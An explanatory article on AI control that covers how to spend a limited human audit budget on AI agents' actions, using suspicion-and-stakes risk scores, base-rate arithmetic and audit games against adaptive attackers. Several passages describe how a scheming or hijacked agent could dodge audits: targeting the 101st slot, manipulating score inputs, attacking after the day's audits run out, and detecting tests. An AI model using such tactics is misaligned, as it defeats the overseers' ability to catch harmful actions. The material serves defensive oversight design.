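# Allocating a limited audit budget for AI agents by contextual risk scores

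## Auditing AI actions with a limited budget

Risk-based auditing of AI agents uses a computed score to decide which of an agent's actions a person will check. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task, choosing each step itself, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or making a payment. One organisation may run many agents at once, and its staff can closely check only a small share of what they do. A second program that is cheaper to run therefore reads and scores every action, and staff check the highest-scoring actions first.

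*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at selected points instead, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Agents also take more actions that need checking than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that the share of tools that let agents act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Oversight also costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this cost reduces the benefit of using an agent, which is that it works without supervision.

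An alternative is to make the agent stop and ask before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of such requests and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Anthropic has since handed most of these decisions to an automated classifier, which checks each tool call instead of prompting the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). *Running auto mode in production* claims, from Anthropic's internal evaluations, that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when clicking through prompts. The agent still stops and a human takes over if the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

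This kind of scoring and auditing is part of AI control, the design of safety measures meant to work even if the model is untrustworthy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such measures as "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems" and lists AI monitors and human auditing among them.

An untrustworthy agent may choose its harmful actions with the audit in mind. The organisation auditing it therefore cannot assume, as a factory sampling bolts from a production line can, that the problems it is looking for occur independently of the inspection.

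### The parts of the scheme

An *action* is one step an agent takes that affects something outside its own text, such as a command, a file change or a payment. A *trusted monitor* is an automated checker that scores every action using little compute and that the organisation assumes will not collude with the agent. This assumption matters because collusion between a monitor and the model it watches is one way for a control scheme to fail, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its safety research. A trusted monitor is not necessarily a skilled one, and it may well be the weaker of the two models. An *audit* is a careful review of one action or session by a person. The *audit budget* is the number of audits, or of reviewer minutes, available in a period.

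The monitor's score can combine two separate judgements. *Suspicion* is the estimated probability that an action is harmful and unauthorised. *Stakes* are the loss if the action is harmful, which depends on how much privilege the action uses, whether anyone can undo it, and how sensitive the things it touches are. An action often scores high on one and low on the other. A strange command in a throwaway test folder is suspicious but puts almost nothing at risk, while a change to a payroll system can look routine but put a lot at risk. Official guidance already uses both judgements. Singapore's governance framework for agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user sets. The first two concern stakes and the third concerns suspicion, but the framework's list doesn't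 rank them, so an auditor with time to check only one action can't use it to choose between an outlier and an irreversible step.

A *contextual risk score* combines suspicion, stakes and facts about the situation in one number, which the organisation uses to decide which actions to audit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *STARS* why the score should include the situation, using the example of a tool that runs commands on a computer. An agent that uses the tool to list local files does no harm. If the agent has just read a planted instruction to collect secrets and send them elsewhere, a call to the same tool may be the start of a theft. The tool's permissions are identical in both cases, so a score based only on what the tool can do would rate the two calls the same.

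### A worked example

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day. It sets a *threshold*, the score above which the monitor flags an action for audit. Three rates then describe what happens:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of benign actions that the monitor flags. Let it be 0.4%.
- The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. Let it be 83%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful. Let one action a day be harmful, which is 1 in 100,000.

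The day is hypothetical, though the first two figures match the error rates that Anthropic measured for its classifier.

The monitor flags 0.4% of roughly 100,000 benign actions, so about 400. At three minutes each, those flags take 20 hours to review, which is two and a half people doing nothing else all day. On average 0.83 of the day's flags is real. About one flag in 480, then, points at an actual harmful action. In symbols, with $b$ for the base rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

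$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}=\frac{0.00001\times 0.83}{0.00001\times 0.83+0.99999\times 0.004}\approx 0.0021.$$

A monitor that caught every harmful action, with the same false positive rate, would improve the ratio only to about one in 400. A monitor that still missed 17% of harmful actions but raised a tenth as many false alarms would improve it to about one in 49, and reviewing would take two hours instead of twenty. The false positive rate determines the workload because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate, so moving it does not solve the problem.

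The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. One security officer, who has other duties, answers the alarms. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, the site needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson believed that the officer would then soon learn to ignore all the alarms, even on days with enough time to investigate every one, but the paper did not test this.

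The paper also states that its base rates are assumptions, and so is the example's rate of one harmful action in 100,000. If the true figure were one harmful action a month, the reviewers would still do 20 hours of work each day but would find only one real case in about 14,500 flags. The organisation would struggle to tell the two situations apart for weeks, because both would produce a long run of false alarms.

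The monitor does not flag the roughly 99,600 actions a day that score below the threshold. On average, 0.17 of these actions is harmful, so any single unflagged action is almost certainly fine, but about one harmful action every six days still passes without a reviewer seeing it.

### Three ways to spend the budget

Now give the organisation less than it needs: one reviewer with five hours a day, enough for 100 audits.

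The organisation could pick the 100 actions uniformly at random. The harmful action then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an audit, so it would take close to three years, on average, to catch the first one. Srikumar and Nguyen mention the same sampling rate in network security, where engineers log one packet in every 1,000. Random sampling is poor at finding rare harms, but it has two advantages that the other methods lack. An agent cannot lower its chance of an audit by making its actions look harmless, and the sample gives a fair estimate of how common harm is, provided harm is common enough to turn up in it.

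The reviewer could instead take the 100 most suspicious actions. How well this works depends on the order within the 400 flags. If the monitor ranks flagged actions no better than chance, the reviewer sees a quarter of them and reaches the harmful action on 21% of days. If the harmful action always ranks in the top 100 when flagged, the figure is the full 83%. Both rates are hundreds of times higher than random choice would give. But ranking by suspicion ignores how much harm an action could do. An agent that keeps running odd commands in a test folder can fill the queue day after day while a more damaging action at place 150 goes unreviewed.

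A contextual risk score accounts for the stakes of an action as well as how suspicious it looks. Suppose the monitor assigns a 5% probability of harm to a deletion that would cost £200 to put right, and 1% to a change of bank details that could lose £500,000. The deletion ranks first by suspicion, but its expected loss (probability multiplied by damage) is only £10, compared with £5,000 for the change of bank details. Reviewing by expected loss will probably find fewer harmful actions but should prevent more damage, provided that the damage estimates are reasonably accurate.

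Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three queues of this kind in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, though the queues held answers from AI assistants, not agents' actions. The researchers planted an error in half of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and allowed 144 reviews. Random order left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by the estimated chance of error left 60.5%. A third ranking multiplied that chance by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and how much the error mattered, then divided by the cost of review, which was the same for every answer. It left 60.0%, the lowest figure possible with 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers.

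By that count the two informed rankings tied. But the ranking by chance of error selected about 43 answers that the available evidence was enough to correct, while the richer ranking selected about 102. After those corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the ranking by chance of error and 72% under the richer one. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by severity, however, the richer ranking left more error uncorrected than the other, because the most serious errors were often hard to fix and so ranked low.

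The experiment supports the modest conclusion that, with the detector and budget held nearly constant, the ranking formula can change the result a good deal, and can worsen it for whatever the formula undervalues. It provides little evidence about rates, because half the answers were wrong, compared with one action in 100,000 in the example above. Park and colleagues limit their claim to a constructed benchmark. The test also included nothing that tried to stay out of the audit queue.

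### When the agent knows the rule

That omission matters more for some failures than for others. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and exceeds what the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, someone hijacks it with planted instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. In the first two cases, nobody is trying to manipulate the risk score, so past error rates are a reasonable guide to future ones. They may be less reliable in the last two, because the attacker or the agent may be trying to keep the score low.

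Whether a contextual risk score is worth using therefore depends on two questions. The first is how well it performs against an *adaptive attacker*, an audited party that knows or learns the audit rule and chooses its actions accordingly. If auditors always read only the 100 actions with the highest scores, an attacker who can predict the scores can aim for 101st place and avoid being audited. Random selection gives every action some chance of being audited, which is one reason to keep some of it even when a score is available.

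An agent can also exploit the scoring rule itself, largely through *manipulable features*, the inputs to the score that the audited party can easily change. One such input is the agent's account of its own reasons. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its classifier reads, so that the agent cannot use it to cause a bad decision. An organisation cannot remove everything the agent influences, because the agent also chooses the actions. Each fact added to make the score more informative may give the agent another input to manipulate, so context that helps catch accidents could make the score less reliable against an adversarial agent.

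Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with a different limitation. Game theory can derive the best audit rule against a clever attacker, given what each side wants and knows, but it cannot establish that a real agent resembles that attacker. Statistical methods can hold the false positive rate to a chosen level using only records of harmless actions, as long as future actions resemble past ones. Estimating the catch rate requires examples of harm, which are scarce; Anthropic had 52 real ones for its test. Simulations can easily run a rule against thousands of attacks, but the results are only as good as the attacks and payoffs their designers chose. Experiments on AI models show what particular models do when their instructions clash or when they believe they are being tested, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can now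 often detect a test, which makes the results less trustworthy. Tests on agents' tool calls measure a score's errors on nearly realistic data, but a fixed set of recorded attacks cannot change in response to the score. Studies of human reviewers measure how many of the real cases sent to them they recognise. If real cases are far more common in a study than in a queue where they make up one in 480, the study is weaker evidence of how vigilant reviewers would be in that queue. Other fields have long experience of using risk-targeted inspection on people with something to hide, but those people could be fined or jailed, and it is unclear what would serve as a similar deterrent for an AI agent.

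## Combining suspicion with stakes in one score

If an agent does not react to audits, the best order of review follows from a short calculation. For each action $i$, let $p_i$ be its suspicion, $L_i$ its stakes, $r_i$ the share of that loss an audit can still prevent, and $t_i$ the minutes the audit takes. An action that nobody audits costs the organisation $p_iL_i$ on average. An audit saves $p_iL_ir_i$ of this and uses $t_i$ minutes, so each minute of reviewing saves

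$$\frac{p_i\,L_i\,r_i}{t_i}.$$

The reviewer should start with the action for which this ratio is highest and work down until time runs out, because a minute spent on an action with a higher ratio prevents more loss.

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected loss. The other two describe the review, and leaving them out can be expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the model's computation 20 to 25%.

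### Ranking three actions

Suppose three actions are waiting, and an audit of any of them would come in time to prevent the whole loss ($r=1$).

| Action | Probability of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected loss | Saved per minute, one-minute reviews | Saved per minute, payment takes ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd command in a test folder | 0.2 | £500 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Bulk edit of customer records | 0.02 | £10,000 | £200 | £200 | £200 |
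| Payment to a new supplier | 0.001 | £1,000,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £100 |

Ranking by suspicion puts the command first and the payment last, while ranking by expected loss reverses the order. A reviewer with time to check only one action would save £100 on average using the first ranking and £1,000 using the second.

But checking a new supplier properly takes longer than glancing at a command. If checking the payment takes ten minutes and checking each of the others still takes one, the edit ranks first and the payment ties with the command at £100 per minute of checking.

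A reviewer who has exactly ten minutes and follows this ranking checks the edit first, has too little time left for the payment, and so checks the command instead, saving £300 in total. Spending all ten minutes on the payment would have saved £1,000. This is the knapsack problem. Ranking by ratio is exactly right only if the reviewer can split the work into small pieces. Otherwise the ranking can fall short of the best plan, but by no more than the value of the first audit that does not fit. Over a five-hour shift of short reviews, this shortfall is usually a small part of the total. Towards the end of the shift, it is worth checking whether one long review would do more good than several short ones.

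### Estimating the stakes

The suspicion comes from the monitor, but an organisation can work out most of the stakes from records it already keeps, such as permission lists, backup schedules, payment limits and data classifications. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists what to look for. It treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, without specifying the function. The factors it lists for impact include the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are easy to reverse.

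IMDA wrote the list for judging whole deployments, but the same factors can give a rough loss for a single action:

$$L = n\,v\,u + k.$$

Privilege determines $n$, the number of items the action can reach. Sensitivity determines $v$, the damage if one item is lost, altered or exposed. Irreversibility determines $u$, the share of the damage that remains after repair, and $k$ is the cost of the repair.

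Suppose an agent has access to 2,000 customer records, each worth £50. If it wrongly deletes them and last night's backup restores all but 2%, at a cost of £300 in staff time, the loss is £2,300. If it emails the same records to a stranger, the leak cannot be undone and the loss is £100,000. The agent's privilege and the data's sensitivity are the same in both cases, so the losses differ only because of whether someone can undo the action.

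Reversibility isn't always obvious from the action itself. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong time, but it can't take back a message it sent to an outside party.

Estimates like these are rough, but the ranking can tolerate some error. In the table, with one-minute reviews, the payment ranks above the edit unless its estimated loss is more than five times the true figure.

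### Reviewing before execution

How much of the loss an audit can prevent depends on when it happens. A reviewer who checks the supplier payment before it leaves the bank can prevent all of the loss. If the bank could recover only a tenth of the money a day later, a ten-minute review at that point would save £10 a minute instead of £100.

The formula therefore ranks irreversible actions near the bottom of a queue of completed actions. This order is right for that queue, because a reviewer can do little about a payment that has settled. But an organisation that used only this queue would not prevent its worst losses. Irreversible actions with a high expected loss need to be held until a reviewer has checked them. A hold is worthwhile if $p_iL_ir_i$ exceeds the combined cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. Auditing a completed action may still expose a faulty agent before it acts again,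 but the formula omits this benefit unless the organisation adds it.

IMDA recommends getting human approval before an agent carries out a sensitive action, and denying the action by default if nobody is available to approve it. Its framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes. The timing of review at Dayos follows reversibility much as the formula suggests, but the case study includes no error rates to show how well the tiers work.

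Financial regulators have started to use similar criteria. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for assessing an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. SAFR is meant to keep agents within mandates and risk boundaries that the institution has already set, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes SAFR as neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

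The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Mills Review* of AI in retail finance connects an agent's autonomy to the risk of the activity, how easily its decisions can be reversed and the strength of governance. As Freshfields (2026) summarises it, a firm might automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and keep stronger human controls on high-value actions. The review also warns that as firms delegate more, risk moves from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. A firm that estimates $L$ from its own losses would miss the wider harm. If many banks' agents make the same mistake on the same day, the damage could be much greater than the sum of the banks' separate estimates.

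### Weighted averages and reserves

Two recent proposals combine the factors in different ways. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average. A language model scores an action between 0 and 1 on each of several "dimensions" of risk, such as privacy or fairness, in each context where the dimension applies. If $\bar s_d$ is the action's average score on dimension $d$ and $u_d$ is the weight of that dimension, the overall score is

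$$\gamma = 100\times\frac{\sum_d u_d\,\bar s_d}{\sum_d u_d}.$$

Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies mitigations to those between 30 and 60, and sends those above 60 to a person.

An average lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to field-specific dimensions and 10% to hazards specific to the action. With those weights, an action that scores the maximum on every action-specific hazard and zero elsewhere gets 10 out of 100, well inside the band for automatic approval. AURA also scores how unevenly the risk is spread, and this action would get 60 out of 100 on that measure. The paper recommends a targeted review when the average is low and the risk is highly uneven. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so an organisation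 adopting them would need a separate rule for uneven risk.

A weighted average can also overrate harmless actions. If suspicion and stakes each had half the weight, an obviously legitimate payroll run with zero suspicion and maximum stakes would score 50, even though its expected loss is zero. But a weighted average can include harms, such as unfair treatment, that few organisations would know how to price.

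Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance instead. Software between the agent and its tools estimates how much more the organisation could lose from each proposed action than from a safe alternative. If the remaining budget can cover a reserve for that amount, the action goes ahead and the budget shrinks. If not, the software substitutes a safe default: a preview for a change to existing data, a log entry for a deletion, or a draft for a large payment. Any action that commits an outside party goes to a person, and this class takes priority over the others because the organisation cannot undo such a commitment alone. Reading data, adding data and making payments below a fixed cap do not reduce the budget. Chen leaves the pricing of privacy to future work, so the method does not yet cover an agent that reads records it should not.

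The paper's "authority frontier" is the share of the agent's proposed authority, weighted by importance, that each budget releases. In a simulated refund desk with five scenarios, the average loss was \$302 without controls. A budget of 400 released 63% of the authority at a loss of \$52, while a budget of 1,000 released all of it and the loss returned to \$302. Losses rose more sharply in a database test, for which Chen replayed 360 recorded runs by three models. Budgets up to 5,250 allowed no loss. The average loss was about \$227 at 6,250 and \$947 at 6,500, because the larger budget was enough to allow deleting a whole table.

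Chen then ran the three models live on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, the software prevented all of the loss in all 30 runs, which is less impressive than it sounds because every risky action required more than 500. With 6,500, two of the models deleted a table that was still in use in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The high-budget result shows how the method differs from an audit queue. Chen's formula for how much of the budget an action uses has no separate term for suspicion, so a budget that allows a legitimate deletion also allows a mistaken one.

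A reserve also differs from an expected loss. Chen requires that, with high probability, the total loss never exceeds the total reserve, and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the actions. Suppose the supplier payment has a 0.1% chance of losing £1 million. If 100 actions share the 5%, each may have at most a 0.05% chance of exceeding its reserve, so the payment needs a reserve of the full £1 million. If only 20 actions share it, the payment needs no reserve, because each is allowed a 0.25% chance. The expected loss is £1,000 in both cases. A reserve suits an organisation that must not lose more than a fixed sum, but expected loss per minute is the better guide to what a reviewer should read next.

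Neither proposal provides loss figures that an organisation could copy directly. The budget needed to release half of the authority ranged from 289 for refunds to 6,457 for the database. The larger figure is doubtful because elsewhere the paper places it beyond the largest budget tested. Chen also found that pricing small payments separately let through a total that the software would have blocked as one payment. Chen then revised the rules to count related payments together.

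### Objections to multiplying

Many organisations have no estimates of probability or of loss in pounds. They rate likelihood and severity on short scales and multiply the ratings, a practice that Louis Anthony Cox criticised in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A severity of 3 is worse than a severity of 1, but not necessarily three times as bad, so the product has no definite meaning.

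The three actions show how this goes wrong. Suppose likelihood scores 1 below 1%, 2 up to 10% and 3 above that, while severity scores 1 below £1,000, 2 up to £100,000 and 3 above that. The command gets 3 × 1 = 3, the edit 2 × 2 = 4, and the payment 1 × 3 = 3. The edit ranks first, and the payment ties with the command even though the payment's expected loss is ten times as large. Cox showed that such tables can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random if frequency and severity are negatively correlated. The two are negatively correlated in this example, and may well be in practice, because most uses of powerful permissions are routine.

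The remedy is to keep the rough bands but attach a typical quantity to each, for example 0.3%, 3% and 30% for likelihood and £300, £10,000 and £1 million for severity. Multiplying likelihood by severity then gives £90 for the command, £300 for the edit and £3,000 for the payment, which ranks them correctly. Cox's objection also applies to AURA's scores from 0 to 1, since nothing ensures that 0.8 means twice as much risk as 0.4.

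Double counting is a subtler problem. A monitor may already give a higher suspicion score to a command because it uses administrator rights. If the stakes also rise with privilege, the product seems to count the same fact twice. Whether it really does depends on what the two numbers mean. Writing $x$ for everything known about the action, and assuming that harmless actions cost nothing,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid x]=P(\text{harmful}\mid x)\times\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid\text{harmful},x].$$

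Privilege can properly affect both terms. IMDA lists access to external systems under impact, because an agent with such access can leak data to outsiders, and under likelihood, because outsiders can more easily plant instructions for it. The error arises when the monitor reports how alarming an action would be instead of how likely it is to be harmful. If administrator commands are harmful 0.1% of the time and the monitor reports 1%, those commands get ten times the priority they should. An organisation can reduce this error by asking the monitor only whether the action is unauthorised, taking the stakes from permission records, and comparing the monitor's estimates with audit results separately for each level of privilege.

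That comparison of expected losses requires calibrated suspicion, meaning that about 2% of the actions the monitor scores at 2% turn out to be harmful. Ranking by suspicion alone requires only that the scores be in the right order. If a monitor doubles every probability, the ranking by expected loss does not change. But if it reports the square of each true probability, the three scores become 0.04, 0.0004 and 0.000001, still in the correct order of suspicion. The expected losses become £20, £4 and £1, which moves the payment from first place to last.

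This is the most serious of the three objections, because calibration is hardest to check for rare, high-stakes actions. Auditing 10,000 such actions would find about ten harmful ones if the true rate is 0.1%, and about one if it is 0.01%. Few organisations could audit that many payments of £1 million. One partial answer is to set a minimum probability for high-stakes actions, so that a very low estimate from the monitor cannot put them at the bottom of the queue. Another is to review every action whose potential loss exceeds a set amount, provided there are few of them. The second approach needs no probability estimate, which is a good reason for official guidance to require approval of irreversible actions, even though the requirement looks crude compared with a formula.

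### When reviewers keep no record

The expected-loss rule ranks single actions, and a reviewer who has checked one need not check it again. William Press considered a different problem in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009). A screener picks people for checks again and again, looking for a single offender, and keeps no record of who has already passed. Let $p_i$ now be the prior probability that party $i$ is the offender, and $q_i$ the chance that any given check falls on that party. If party $i$ is the offender, finding them takes $1/q_i$ checks on average, so the expected number of checks is

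$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

Setting the derivative of this sum equal for every party gives $p_i/q_i^2$ the same value throughout, so the best $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$.

Suppose one party has a prior probability of guilt of 0.5 and 100 others have 0.005 each. Uniform sampling needs 101 checks on average to find the guilty party. Sampling in proportion to the prior also needs 101, because each party's prior times its expected number of checks equals 1. This method takes two checks on average if the main suspect is guilty, but 200 if someone else is, since half of the checks go to the innocent main suspect. The square-root rule gives the main suspect one check in 11 and each of the others one in 110, so the expected number is $0.5\times 11+0.5\times 110=60.5$.

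A screener who kept a list of the people already checked would do better still. Checking the main suspect once and then each of the others in turn takes about 26 checks on average. An action log records which actions a reviewer has seen, so the square-root rule is not a reason to stop ranking individual actions. The rule is useful for parties that stay in service for months, such as agents or user accounts, if auditors sample them repeatedly and cannot carry results over from one check to the next. Separate audit teams or privacy rules could prevent auditors from carrying results over. Press's calculation also assumes that a check always exposes the offender. If a check worked only one time in ten, all three sampling figures would grow tenfold and the square-root rule would still be best.

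The rule can also account for stakes and review time. If party $i$, when guilty, does $\ell_i$ damage per minute until someone catches it, and a check takes $t_i$ minutes, then the frequency of checks that minimises expected damage is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i\ell_i/t_i}$. The ratio under the square root is much like the one that ranks single actions.

Both rules assume that the probabilities stay the same whatever the auditors do. That assumption fails against an adaptive attacker, who can switch to an account that gets fewer checks.

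## Audit games: allocating reviews against an attacker who adapts

An auditor facing an adaptive attacker has to set its audit rates by anticipating how the attacker will respond. Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define it in *Inspection games in arms control* as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party, the inspectee, is meeting a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking.

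Early models dealt with arms treaties. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Dresher pointed out that a violator might tamper with the items before the inspector draws a sample, much as an AI agent might change the inputs to its own risk score. A later survey, *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), presents the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to cases where an opponent who knows the test may have produced the data.

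*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to organisations that check their own staff. Its main example is a hospital whose employees can open patients' records. The hospital can investigate only some of these accesses, and it also chooses how severely to punish a violation.

### Committing to a rule

In an audit game, the auditor first fixes the probability of auditing each action. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which actions will be chosen for audit, and then picks the action with the highest expected gain. Fixing the probabilities in advance is called *commitment*, and a game with this order of moves is a Stackelberg game.

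Blocki and colleagues argue for assuming that the attacker knows the rule, since an attacker may learn it by watching and an audit scheme, like a cipher, should still work when everyone knows how it operates.

Commitment can also help the auditor. If audits deter an attacker completely, the auditor finds nothing and is tempted to save money by skipping them, and an attacker who expects this will attack. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analysed an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If neither side can commit, both act at random, and the inspectee sometimes breaks the rules. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule, and a caught violation harms both sides, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

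That last condition matters because the inspectee in this model can count the inspector's visits. An agent that knew reviewers had used up the day's audits by three o'clock could attack until midnight without being audited. For actions that can wait for review, the organisation can avoid this by drawing the day's audits after the last action. For actions that need review before execution, it has to keep some reviewer time in reserve all day. Software that draws the audits and fills the reviewers' queue also makes it harder for a busy team to skip them.

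### A worked example

Suppose an organisation's agents take 2,000 actions in a day: 100 with high privilege, 400 with medium and 1,500 with low. Its reviewers can audit 200 of them. One of the agents may be an attacker that will misuse a single action. If that action escapes audit, the attacker gains 100 for high privilege, 40 for medium or 10 for low. If the reviewers audit it, the attacker gains nothing.

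Suppose misusing an action is worth $w$ to the attacker, and the action is audited with probability $a$. The attacker's expected gain from misusing it is $(1-a)w$.

If the reviewers choose 200 actions uniformly at random, every action has a 10% chance of an audit, so the attacker misuses a high-privilege action and expects to gain 90. If the reviewers instead audit all 100 high-privilege actions and a random quarter of the medium ones, the attacker's expected gain is zero from a high-privilege action, $0.75\times 40=30$ from a medium one and 10 from a low one, so the attacker chooses a medium action.

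This plan spends more than it needs to on the high-privilege actions. The attacker already prefers medium actions, so the reviewers can move some audits from high to medium without making a high-privilege attack the better choice. They should keep moving audits until the two kinds of attack offer the same gain. Call that gain $g$. The audit probabilities are then $1-g/100$ for high-privilege actions and $1-g/40$ for medium ones, and together they must use the whole budget:

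$$100\left(1-\frac{g}{100}\right)+400\left(1-\frac{g}{40}\right)=200,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{300}{11}\approx 27.3.$$

High-privilege actions are therefore audited about 73% of the time and medium-privilege ones about 32%. Low-privilege actions are not audited, because an attacker would gain only 10 from one, less than the 27.3 they can expect elsewhere. No other plan can do better, because reducing the attacker's expected gain below 27.3 would mean raising the audit probability of every high- and medium-privilege action, which would take more than 200 audits.

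| Audit rule | High | Medium | Low | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| In proportion to value | 49% | 20% | 5% | 51 |
| All high, a predictable quarter of medium | 100% | 0% or 100% | 0% | 40 |
| All high, a random quarter of medium | 100% | 25% | 0% | 30 |
| Equalised | 73% | 32% | 0% | 27.3 |

Blocki and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds more generally. Apart from some boundary cases, the best rule makes the attacker indifferent between all targets with any chance of being audited. The other targets are worth so little that the auditor can ignore them.

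### Stakes, randomness and staffing

Most of the improvement in the table comes from taking the stakes into account. Auditing the 200 most valuable actions in a fixed order cuts the attacker's gain from 90 to 40. Choosing the medium actions at random, with the same number of audits, cuts it to 30. Exact equalisation lowers it by less than 3 more. An organisation without good enough data for exact equalisation can still get most of the benefit from rough privilege classes and a random draw.

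The draw has to be unpredictable, because an agent that knows which 100 medium actions reviewers will check can misuse a different one and gain the full 40. For this reason, the system that *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes for managing long-lived personal agents randomises its audit schedule. The paper argues that "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". This slightly overstates the point, because predictable audits in the example still keep the attacker away from the high-privilege actions and limit its gain to 40 instead of 100.

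The stakes also determine how much each extra audit lowers the attacker's gain. The first 60 audits should all go to high-privilege actions, and each lowers the gain by 1. After that, medium-privilege actions need audits too, and each extra audit lowers the gain by only 1/11. Beyond 390 audits, low-privilege actions also need some, and the reduction per audit drops to 1/161. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a similar result for people who may exaggerate their claims for benefits or credit. If the budget is below a certain level, everyone may claim the highest category, and the best response is to audit only that category.

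At the optimum, the attacker is indifferent between a high-privilege action and a medium one, but the auditor may well care which it chooses, because a high-privilege attack has a 73% chance of being audited and a medium one only 32%. Moving one audit from the high-privilege actions to the medium ones makes a high-privilege attack slightly more attractive. The attacker's expected gain rises to 28.3, but it now attacks where the auditor has a 72% chance of catching it. The change may be worthwhile if catching the agent prevents later attacks.

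Staffing can change the calculation, because not every reviewer can check every action. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to auditors who can each check only certain targets, such as managers who review only their own staff. The audit probabilities for any group of targets cannot add up to more than the number of audits that qualified people can carry out. Suppose only security specialists may review high-privilege actions and they have time for 50 reviews. Half of those actions then go unreviewed, and the attacker can expect 50 however the organisation uses its other 150 audits. Training more specialists would help, but hiring more general reviewers would not. The auditor can always turn a set of probabilities that meets all these limits into a random choice among actual work schedules.

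### Uncertain payoffs

The example assumed that the auditor knows what each action is worth to the attacker. Blocki and colleagues write that the inputs to such a model are never known with certainty. An AI agent's aims are also harder to guess than a dishonest employee's. The auditor can avoid guessing by using the organisation's losses in place of the attacker's gains. The calculation then minimises the greatest expected loss from any single attack. If the losses from misused actions are 100, 40 and 10, the expected loss from an attack cannot exceed 27.3, whatever the attacker wants.

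The organisation still has to estimate its own losses correctly. If misusing a medium action really causes a loss of 60, the expected loss is about 41. Errors about low-privilege actions are worse, because nobody audits those actions. Suppose some of them expose a password that leads to greater access, so that misusing one causes a loss of 50. The attacker can cause that loss with no risk of an audit.

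Setting aside 20 of the 200 audits for random low-privilege actions would raise the greatest expected loss in the original example from 27.3 to 29.1. Those 20 audits would reach only one low-privilege action in 75, too few to protect these actions. But they might reveal that the organisation had misclassified some of them, and it could then change the permissions or the audit rates.

Das and colleagues also give a learning rule for an auditor that does not know what mix of people it faces. Over many rounds, the rule's average result approaches that of the best fixed policy, but the auditor must still know the payoffs.

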